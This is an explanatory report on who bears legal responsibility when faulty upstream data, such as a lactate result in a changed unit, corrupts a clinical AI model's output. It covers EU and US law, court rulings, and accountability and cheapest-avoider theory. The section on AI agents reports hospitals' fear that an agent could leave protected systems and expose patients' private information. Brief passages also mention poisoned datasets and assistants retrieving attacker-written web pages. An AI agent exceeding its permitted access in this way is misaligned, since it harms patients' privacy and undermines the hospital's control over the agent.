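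The manufacturer is liable for such a service only if it provides the service or authorises or consents to the connection. According to the recitals, making a connection technically possible is not consent. A vendor that connects its model to a named laboratory could therefore be liable for a fault in the feed. A vendor whose model accepts lactate values from any source probably would not be liable for that fault, but a patient could still argue that the model was defective because it did not check units. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it.

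If the model is defective, the vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a laboratory contributed to the harm. It can't exclude this liability by contract either. It can try to recover money from other companies liable for the same damage.

### Proving a defect that left no trace

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect in any of these cases, unless the defendant disproves it:

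- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

A silent failure is rarely an obvious malfunction. Breaking Article 15 of the AI Act could trigger the presumption about safety rules, but for medical devices only after August 2028. Until then, a patient would have to rely on a breach of medical device law, the defendant's refusal to disclose evidence, or the complexity of the case. The defendant has to disclose only evidence it holds. If the patient sues the vendor, the hospital may hold the messages that show the change of unit, and the patient would need another legal route to obtain them.

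Courts had already started to ease the burden of proof. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective if its product group had an abnormally high failure rate, even if the patient had not shown that the individual device was faulty. Similar evidence might weaken a patient's case after an upstream fault. If the model fails at one hospital and works at 50 others, the pattern suggests that the problem is in the hospital's data rather than the software.

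A patient who sues a hospital for negligence has to do so under national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed common rules for such claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The FDA's position on monitoring and planned changes

In the US, the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. In guidance from 2022, the FDA treated software that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis as a device. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to decision support.

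If a model is a medical device, its manufacturer has most of the duties. The manufacturer must investigate complaints, control the quality of what it buys, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting other malfunctions is voluntary. The hospital's laboratory is not the manufacturer's supplier, so the purchasing rules do not cover it.

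No general FDA rule requires manufacturers to keep measuring their models' accuracy in use, although the agency can require studies of particular devices. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance and respond to changes, including changes in the input data. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice.

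A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing future modifications, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

A sepsis vendor could use a plan to add support for lactate in mg/dL. The plan would make the repair faster once somebody knows it is needed, but it wouldn't help anyone discover that a laboratory has changed its unit. Manufacturers also don't have to submit a plan.

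### Transparency rules for models in health records

HTI-1, a federal rule published in January 2024, required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive model they supplied. The information, required from January 2025, included the model's inputs, how the developers had tested it and how they would monitor its validity. The rule did not require developers to supply this information for models that hospitals obtained elsewhere.

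In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation, HTI-5. The proposal does not change the law until the department issues a final rule, so a hospital should check whether it has done so before relying on HTI-1.

Even in full force, the rule covers the model rather than each day's data. Under the rule, a hospital could learn that the model uses lactate and how often the developer reviews the model. This would help staff decide what to check, but the rule does not require anyone to do the checking.

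### Laboratory rules, security guidance and bills in Congress

The US rules closest to the lactate fault are the federal regulations for laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. They require a test report to give the unit of measurement where there is one. The laboratory must also send clients relevant updates when a change affects results or their interpretation. If it finds an error in a report, it must promptly notify the person who ordered the test or uses its results, and issue a correction.

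These rules would require the laboratory to tell the hospital about a switch to mg/dL. They do not require the laboratory to tell the model's provider, nor do they require the hospital to pass the notice on. The notice may therefore reach the hospital's laboratory manager but never the team that maintains the feature table.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary joint guidance on AI data security. It covers risks from data suppliers, deliberate tampering and gradual drift. Its advice includes tracking data provenance, using cryptographic hashes to detect altered files, and using digital signatures to confirm who approved a change. Hashes and signatures would help against a poisoned dataset, but a correctly signed message can still contain a lactate result reported in a new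 unit.

Congress has not filled these gaps. "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer, covers the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. None is law, and all three concern the most advanced AI models rather than the data that hospitals feed into ordinary ones.

### How credit reporting divides the same work

The US has more than 50 years of experience with a law about data that crosses organisations. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. It now gives separate duties to three parties:

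| Party | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Furnishers, such as banks that report missed payments | Do not report information they know or have reason to believe is wrong, and investigate disputes that a credit bureau forwards | Regulators for accuracy, and also consumers for failures to investigate forwarded disputes |
| Credit bureaus, which compile the records | Follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days | Regulators and consumers |
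| Users, such as lenders | Have a lawful purpose, and tell consumers when a report contributed to a refusal | Mostly regulators |

The notice from the report's user names the bureau and explains how to get a free copy of the report and dispute it. A person who has lost something because of the data therefore learns where it came from. The user does not have to check whether the report is accurate, whereas the EU's AI Act gives the deployer some responsibility for the system's input data.

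In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. Of these, 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score, 21% got a correction after disputing one, and 13% saw their score change. For 5%, the change was large enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

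These figures count people who had an error in at least one of three reports, so the rate per report is lower. They also leave out errors that consumers could not recognise. The bureaus have changed some practices since, so the figures may not describe the current system.

The dispute process was also weak. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2012 that bureaus forwarded about 85% of disputes to the furnisher, mostly as short codes and generally without the documents consumers had sent. In a 2015 FTC follow-up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, about 70% still believed some of the information was wrong.

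The law has produced many corrections, but it depends heavily on consumers finding errors. A consumer can recognize a loan they never took out, but a patient usually doesn't know their own lactate level, never sees the data a sepsis model receives, and may be too ill to complain. Thirty days is also far too long to correct a score that affects treatment within hours. The parts that would transfer best to medicine are the furnisher's duty not to send data it has reason to think is wrong, and the rule that people must be told which data source contributed to a decision.

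### What vendor contracts disclaim

Contracts between vendors and hospitals are usually confidential, so nobody has a reliable count of the terms they contain. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticised the common "hold harmless" clauses that protected vendors of health record software from liability even when a fault in the software contributed to an injury. Vendors argued that clinicians are trained to recognise and correct errors, but that argument is weak when the clinician receives the same false number as the model.

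Software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for the data it enters, exclude any promise that outputs will be accurate, and cap the vendor's liability. Suppose a vendor charges a hospital $200,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. If a fault leads the hospital to pay a $3 million settlement, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor was entirely to blame.

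Publishers of reference data use similar terms. The licence for LOINC, the catalogue of laboratory codes, provides it "as is" and disclaims warranties. This is understandable for a free catalogue used worldwide, but it leaves hospitals that use it to find any mistakes.

A contract can also create duties that the law does not impose. A data contract could require the laboratory to send 30 days' notice of any change directly to the team that runs the model. Small hospitals have less power to negotiate such terms.

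### Court rulings that turned on bad data

US courts have sometimes held a company liable for passing on another organisation's error. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) concerned a plane crash in Alaska. The pilots had used a chart on which the publisher Jeppesen reproduced the government's faulty landing procedure. Jeppesen argued that it had copied the procedure correctly, but a federal appeals court upheld its liability for a defective product. The court noted that the company could detect such errors and ask the government to correct them.

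The same court reached the opposite result for a book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared aeronautical charts to a compass because people use both as technical tools, and it suggested that software might be treated like the charts. An AI system that answers from a false guideline has features of both a book and a chart.

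Idaho built a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities after discarding about two thirds of its records as incomplete or unreliable. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that the bad data made the formula's results too unreliable, and it held the process unconstitutional. This constitutional duty binds governments, so a private hospital's patients could not use the same argument.

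The Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits who can sue over a wrong record. The credit bureau TransUnion had marked people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. The court let 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case claim damages for the false alert because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The others had the same alert in their files, but the court found no concrete harm because nobody outside TransUnion had received it.

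The ruling gives companies less reason to fear lawsuits over corrupted data that nobody has used yet, even though correcting it at that stage would do the most good. None of these cases involved a clinical AI model, so they suggest how courts might reason about one but don't settle the law.

### The lactate fault under EU and US law

Suppose that the laboratory correctly labels its new results in mg/dL, and the hospital's feature table drops the unit. The hospital bought the model from a vendor, and it counts as a medical device. The main duties are:

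| Party | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Keep personal data accurate, which it did; probably no duty under the AI Act | State the unit and tell the hospital about the change |
| Hospital | Keep personal data accurate now; from August 2028, answer for inputs it controls and monitor the model | Report deaths and serious injuries; no general federal duty to check a model's inputs |
| Model vendor | Pay for injuries from a defect, if it sold the model from 9 December 2026; make new models resilient from August 2028 | Handle complaints and report serious events; no general duty to monitor live inputs |

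In the EU, the AI Act probably doesn't require the laboratory to warn anyone about the change, although the laboratory's contract or national laboratory rules may. In the US, the laboratory has to warn the hospital, but no general federal rule requires the hospital to act on the warning to protect its model. If the model didn't meet the FDA's definition of a device, the FDA also wouldn't require the vendor to handle complaints or report injuries.

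A party without a specific duty can still lose a lawsuit. A US patient could sue the hospital for negligence under state law and argue that a careful hospital would have checked the unit. The court would compare the hospital with others, and if few of them check their models' inputs, the hospital could argue that it met the usual standard of care.

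## Arguments over who should be responsible

No law makes any one organisation responsible for catching the lactate fault. Philosophers, economists, doctors and software companies disagree about who should be responsible, partly because the party that deserves blame may not be the one that could have prevented the harm most easily.

### Harm from many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome, and whether compulsion or ignorance excused them. Ignorance counted as an excuse only if the official had no reason to know better. Thompson rejected blaming the person at the top, because that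 person may have known little, and blaming the whole group, because that treats people who objected the same as people who caused the harm.

By this test, nobody is to blame for the lactate fault as first described, because neither the laboratory nor the model's developers had reason to know what the other was doing. A duty to share information would change that, because once the hospital had told the laboratory about the model, the laboratory would have reason to know that changing its unit without warning could affect it.

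Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She described other obstacles to accountability, such as the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and companies' practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. She also separated accountability from compensation, because an insurer can pay an injured patient without anyone having to explain what went wrong.

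In an AI supply chain, the many hands belong to different organisations. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined this in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Thompson's officials worked for one government, which could in principle question all of them, but nobody has that authority over a laboratory, a hospital and a software vendor. Each organisation also sees only a step or two along the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. The laboratory and the vendor both deal with the hospital, for instance, but not with each other. Power is also uneven, because a few large companies supply general AI services and set the terms for everyone who builds on them.

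### Blame on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compared the operator, who protects the technology by absorbing blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Two of Elish's cases began with misleading data. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. Operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve had stuck open. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts gave those mistakes too much weight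 compared with the systems that had confused the operators.

In medicine, the clinician is the nearest operator. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, says that healthcare providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Contracts can strengthen this tendency. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

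Doctors may also face blame for ignoring AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care, the legal measure of what a reasonable doctor does, may come to include using AI. A doctor could then be at fault both for dismissing a correct sepsis alert and for trusting one based on an incorrect lactate result.

### The cheapest-avoider principle

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not that party did anything wrong. That party then has a reason to pay for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

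The law's initial choice of who is responsible often stands, because organisations beyond each other's accountability horizon can't bargain to change it. If bargaining were free and easy, that choice would matter less. A hospital that had to pay for lactate faults, for example, could pay the laboratory to prevent them.

The party that can prevent an error most cheaply can depend on how many customers the supplier has. Suppose a laboratory would spend $3,000 a year testing for unit changes before release, and each hospital it supplies would spend $500 a year checking the units on arrival. If the laboratory supplies 30 hospitals, their checks cost $15,000 in total, so it is cheaper for the laboratory to test. If it supplies only two, their checks cost $1,000, so it is cheaper for the hospitals to check.

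### What each party can see and do

A data supplier usually knows about a change before anyone else, and correcting it at the source helps every recipient. But suppliers often don't know how others use their data, and they may earn very little from it. A laboratory that runs 40 lactate tests a day at $10 each earns $146,000 a year from them, so a $3 million settlement would take more than 20 years of that income. If suppliers had to pay for every downstream harm, some would stop sharing data. Supplier liability also fails against poisoning, because the supplier is then the attacker and a patient may never identify them.

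The provider knows the assumptions built into the model, including the unit for each input and the value substituted for a missing result. It can write a data check once and send it to every customer. But it usually can't see a hospital's live data, and making it liable for every bad input would give hospitals less reason to maintain their own systems. Providers might also refuse to sell to hospitals with disorganised records, and those hospitals are likely to have the least money.

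The deployer sees the local data and can compare this week's lactates with last week's. In the lactate example, the hospital is also the only party that has contracts with both the laboratory and the vendor, so it can require each to give the other the information it needs. But if deployers are responsible, every hospital has to build similar checks, and small independent hospitals already test their models least.

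Clinicians can examine the patient, ask about an allergy or repeat a blood test, and sometimes only such checks can reveal that a plausible record is false. But in experiments, clinicians often follow wrong advice, and checking everything by hand takes a lot of time. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to compare a score's inputs with the original reports, and one score in 1,000 has a wrong input. Finding each wrong input would take an average of 50 hours, even if the doctor never missed one. Clinicians are therefore well suited to catching errors they can notice at the bedside, but not errors hidden in a feature table.

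### When the cheapest avoider changes with the error

No single party is the cheapest avoider for all the faults described so far:

| Error | Likely cheapest avoider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A production line makes faulty glucose sensors | Manufacturer | It can compare production lines |
| A laboratory changes its unit | Laboratory, if it supplies many hospitals | One test or notice protects all of them |
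| A feature table drops the unit | Hospital | Its staff control the conversion |
| A model treats a lost result as normal without warning anyone | Provider | It chose how the model handles missing values |
| An allergy is in the wrong patient's record | Clinician or pharmacist | They can ask the patient |
| An assistant retrieves a false web page | Whoever chose the sources | The page's author may be an anonymous attacker |

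A rule that followed this table would give each party good incentives, but a court would have to work out which error had occurred before applying it. Silent failures leave little evidence, and each party has a reason to blame the others. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the parties to an AI lawsuit may blame one another and may already have shifted liability by contract.

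The rule could also discourage record-keeping. If a hospital's logs would show that its own feature table dropped the unit, the hospital is better off without them. A legislature could counter this by presuming that a fault lay with any party that failed to keep the records it controlled.

A simpler arrangement would make the hospital, as the deployer, pay the patient first and recover the money from whichever party caused the fault. The patient would have only one party to sue, and the hospital would have a strong reason to keep logs and demand notice of changes. The arrangement's success would depend on the hospital recovering the money. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the hospital may bear most of the cost of a fault it could not have prevented.

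### Joint liability

Under joint liability, a patient can claim the full amount from any of the responsible parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. This suits cases in which the patient can prove that bad data caused the harm but can't prove where the corruption happened. It also protects the patient if one company goes bankrupt.

The usual objection to joint liability is that patients will sue whichever party has the most money. A hospital that was 5% at fault could have to pay everything if the others can't contribute. Joint liability also doesn't settle how the parties should divide the cost among themselves, and that division affects how carefully each one checks the data.

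### Free riding among checkers

Adding checkers to a pipeline can let more errors through if each checker relaxes because the others exist. If three independent checkers each catch 80% of errors, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If each relaxes and catches only 40%, all three miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, which is more than the 20% that one diligent checker would miss alone.

The economist Hal Varian modelled this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). Reliability is a shared good, because a precaution by one party protects the others too. Each party weighs its effort against only its own benefit, so the total effort is too low.

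Who does the work also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Varian found that when only the total effort counts, as with successive checks for the same error, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free-ride. When the result depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the standard for everybody. Passing on a unit of measurement is a weakest-link task. The unit has to be kept in the laboratory's message, the hospital's interface and the feature table, and careful work at two of those steps can't make up for losing it at the third.

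A worked example shows how equal sharing of costs leads to too little checking. Suppose that 100 faulty results enter a pipeline each year, and each one that gets through costs $3,000, which three organisations split equally. Any of them can buy a check that catches 80% of the remaining faults and costs $30,000 a year:

| Check | Additional faults caught | Saving for the organisation that buys it | Saving for all three |
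|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Second | 16 | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| Third | 3.2 | $3,200 | $9,600 |

The group would gain from two checks, but no organisation has a reason to buy the second, because it would spend $30,000 to save itself $16,000. Each organisation would also prefer that another one buy the first. A third check would cost more than it saved the group, so asking every organisation to check everything would waste money.

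Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When a group divides all of a shared gain or loss among its members, no division gives every member the right incentive. In the example, charging each organisation the full $3,000 per fault would make the second check worthwhile. But the charges would total three times the harm, so most of the money would have to be a fine rather than compensation.

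Assigning specific checks to each organisation is more practical. The laboratory could check the units before sending results, and the hospital could check them again on arrival. An organisation that skipped its check would owe the full cost of any fault the check would have caught, whatever the other had done. Neither could then save money by relying on the other.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

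On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published its own division of responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that doctors can't be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

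Tanner reports that the AMA wants accountability to rest with the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm, a principle close to Calabresi's. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, had earlier told TechNation that this would often be the developer, the software vendor, the implementer or the buyer rather than the doctor.

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into practice. Bettelheim lists its main demands:

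- Doctors who use an AI product as intended should have legal protection if it injures a patient.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

One of the AMA's reasons concerns upstream data. An AI system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the doctor may have no way to verify. This is a strong argument for protecting doctors from errors they could not see, but a weaker one for errors they could easily have caught. If a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy says the drug has never caused a reaction, the doctor is in a better position than any vendor to question the record. Under the AMA's own principle, the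 doctor would then still bear some responsibility.

The protection also depends on what "as intended" means. A vendor could write instructions that require doctors to verify every input, then argue that a doctor who didn't was misusing the product. Doctors would then lose the protection in the cases the AMA describes. A law could prevent this by giving no legal effect to instructions that no doctor could realistically follow.

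The rule on required products has a better justification, because a hospital that requires a product has made the choice for the doctor. The rule extends an earlier AMA policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, that anyone who mandates the use of AI should bear all the liability. However, a hospital could avoid the rule by calling a tool optional while expecting everybody to use it.

The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from a liability shield. In June 2026 it also adopted a policy that AI tools should be "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The association is therefore asking that doctors keep authority over AI but carry less of the liability for it. These positions are partly compatible. For example, a doctor decides how fast an infusion pump should deliver a drug, but the manufacturer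 is responsible if the pump delivers it at a different rate.

The proposal has a larger gap for upstream faults, because the three groups it names don't include outside laboratories, device makers that only supply data, or publishers of guidelines. If the laboratory caused the lactate fault, dividing the cost among the doctor, the hospital and the model's developer would leave out the party that could perhaps have prevented it most cheaply.

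### The dispute over indemnity clauses

Bruce reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a patient wins $2 million from a vendor because its model replaced lost lactate results with normal values. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor for all claims arising from the model's use, the hospital may have to repay the $2 million, which leaves the vendor little financial reason to fix the faulty design it chose.

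A vendor that can't inspect a hospital's feature table can reasonably ask the hospital to cover losses caused by errors in it. An indemnity clause that makes each party responsible for the components it controls would follow Calabresi's principle, but one that shifts every loss to the customer would not. The parties would still need records that show which component failed.

### The developers' side

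Developers argue that they can't control how customers use their products. After the University of Michigan team published poor results for Epic's sepsis model in 2021, Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning each hospital needs before deployment. It also said that hospital administrators could see the model's formula and inputs. Knowing the inputs would help a hospital write a unit check, but it would help less with a weak model, because tuning an alert threshold doesn't improve how well the model ranks patients.

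Developers of general-purpose models place more of the responsibility on users through their terms. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy before using them, with human review where appropriate. This is sensible for a company that can't foresee every use of a chatbot. But human review can't be the only protection, because a doctor who reviews an answer based on a false document may find nothing wrong with it.

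Device makers have also resisted broad monitoring duties. Bettelheim reports that their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because many AI systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard for customers to find.

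Each side is partly right. A hospital may not be able to tell why a model gives strange results, but it can notice a ninefold rise in lactate values without understanding the model. The developer understands the model but can't notice that rise without access to the hospital's data. AdvaMed's request to match monitoring to risk is reasonable in principle, but the risk from upstream data depends on each hospital's pipeline and can change after the sale.

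Some developers have accepted more responsibility. The AMA's earlier policy held that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The AMA's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* describes the company IDx as aligned with the association's policy on such systems. Its product, IDx-DR, detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. The software works with a specified camera and rejects images too poor to read, so IDx controls most of what its model receives. The developer of a sepsis model that depends on dozens of outside feeds has much less control, so accepting similar liability would be riskier.

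### AI agents and an insured trial in Utah

AI agents make responsibility harder to assign because they can choose their own data sources and act on what they find. Tanner quotes Anderson describing "a standoff" between many health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will be responsible for agents and control them. Anderson says hospitals are deeply concerned about high-risk uses, especially the risk that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' private information. This is one person's account of private negotiations, so it is better evidence of what hospitals fear than of what developers have refused to accept.

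Responsibility for upstream data may depend more on who controls an agent's permissions than on who built it. A hospital that limits an agent to the hospital's own records and an approved list of guidelines can check those sources in advance. If the developer lets the agent search the open web and the hospital can't turn this off, the developer can more easily prevent harm from false pages. An agent that writes in patients' records also supplies data, so whoever is responsible for its actions should be responsible for those entries too.

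Utah is testing a different approach in a trial run by the company Doctronic, in which AI helps renew prescriptions. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance. When the trial began in January 2026, it covered about 190 common medicines, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was also considering shared liability, and that the insurance might be a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability for partly autonomous systems.

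Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, but it doesn't settle who should have caught the error. Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood pressure drug on Monday, the pharmacy history still lists it on Tuesday, and Doctronic's AI system renews it. Doctronic's insurer might pay and then try to recover the money from the hospital or the pharmacy, or it might refuse to pay if the policy excludes errors in other organisations' records.

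An insurer has a reason to prevent such errors. It could charge less if the company confirms each drug with the patient, or refuse to cover renewals based on records more than a few days old. To set those terms well, it needs to know how often bad records lead to harm, but silent failures produce few claims to learn from. Renewing a familiar medicine is also a narrower task than diagnosing sepsis, so an insurer willing to cover renewals may not be willing to cover sepsis diagnosis at a price a hospital or developer would pay.
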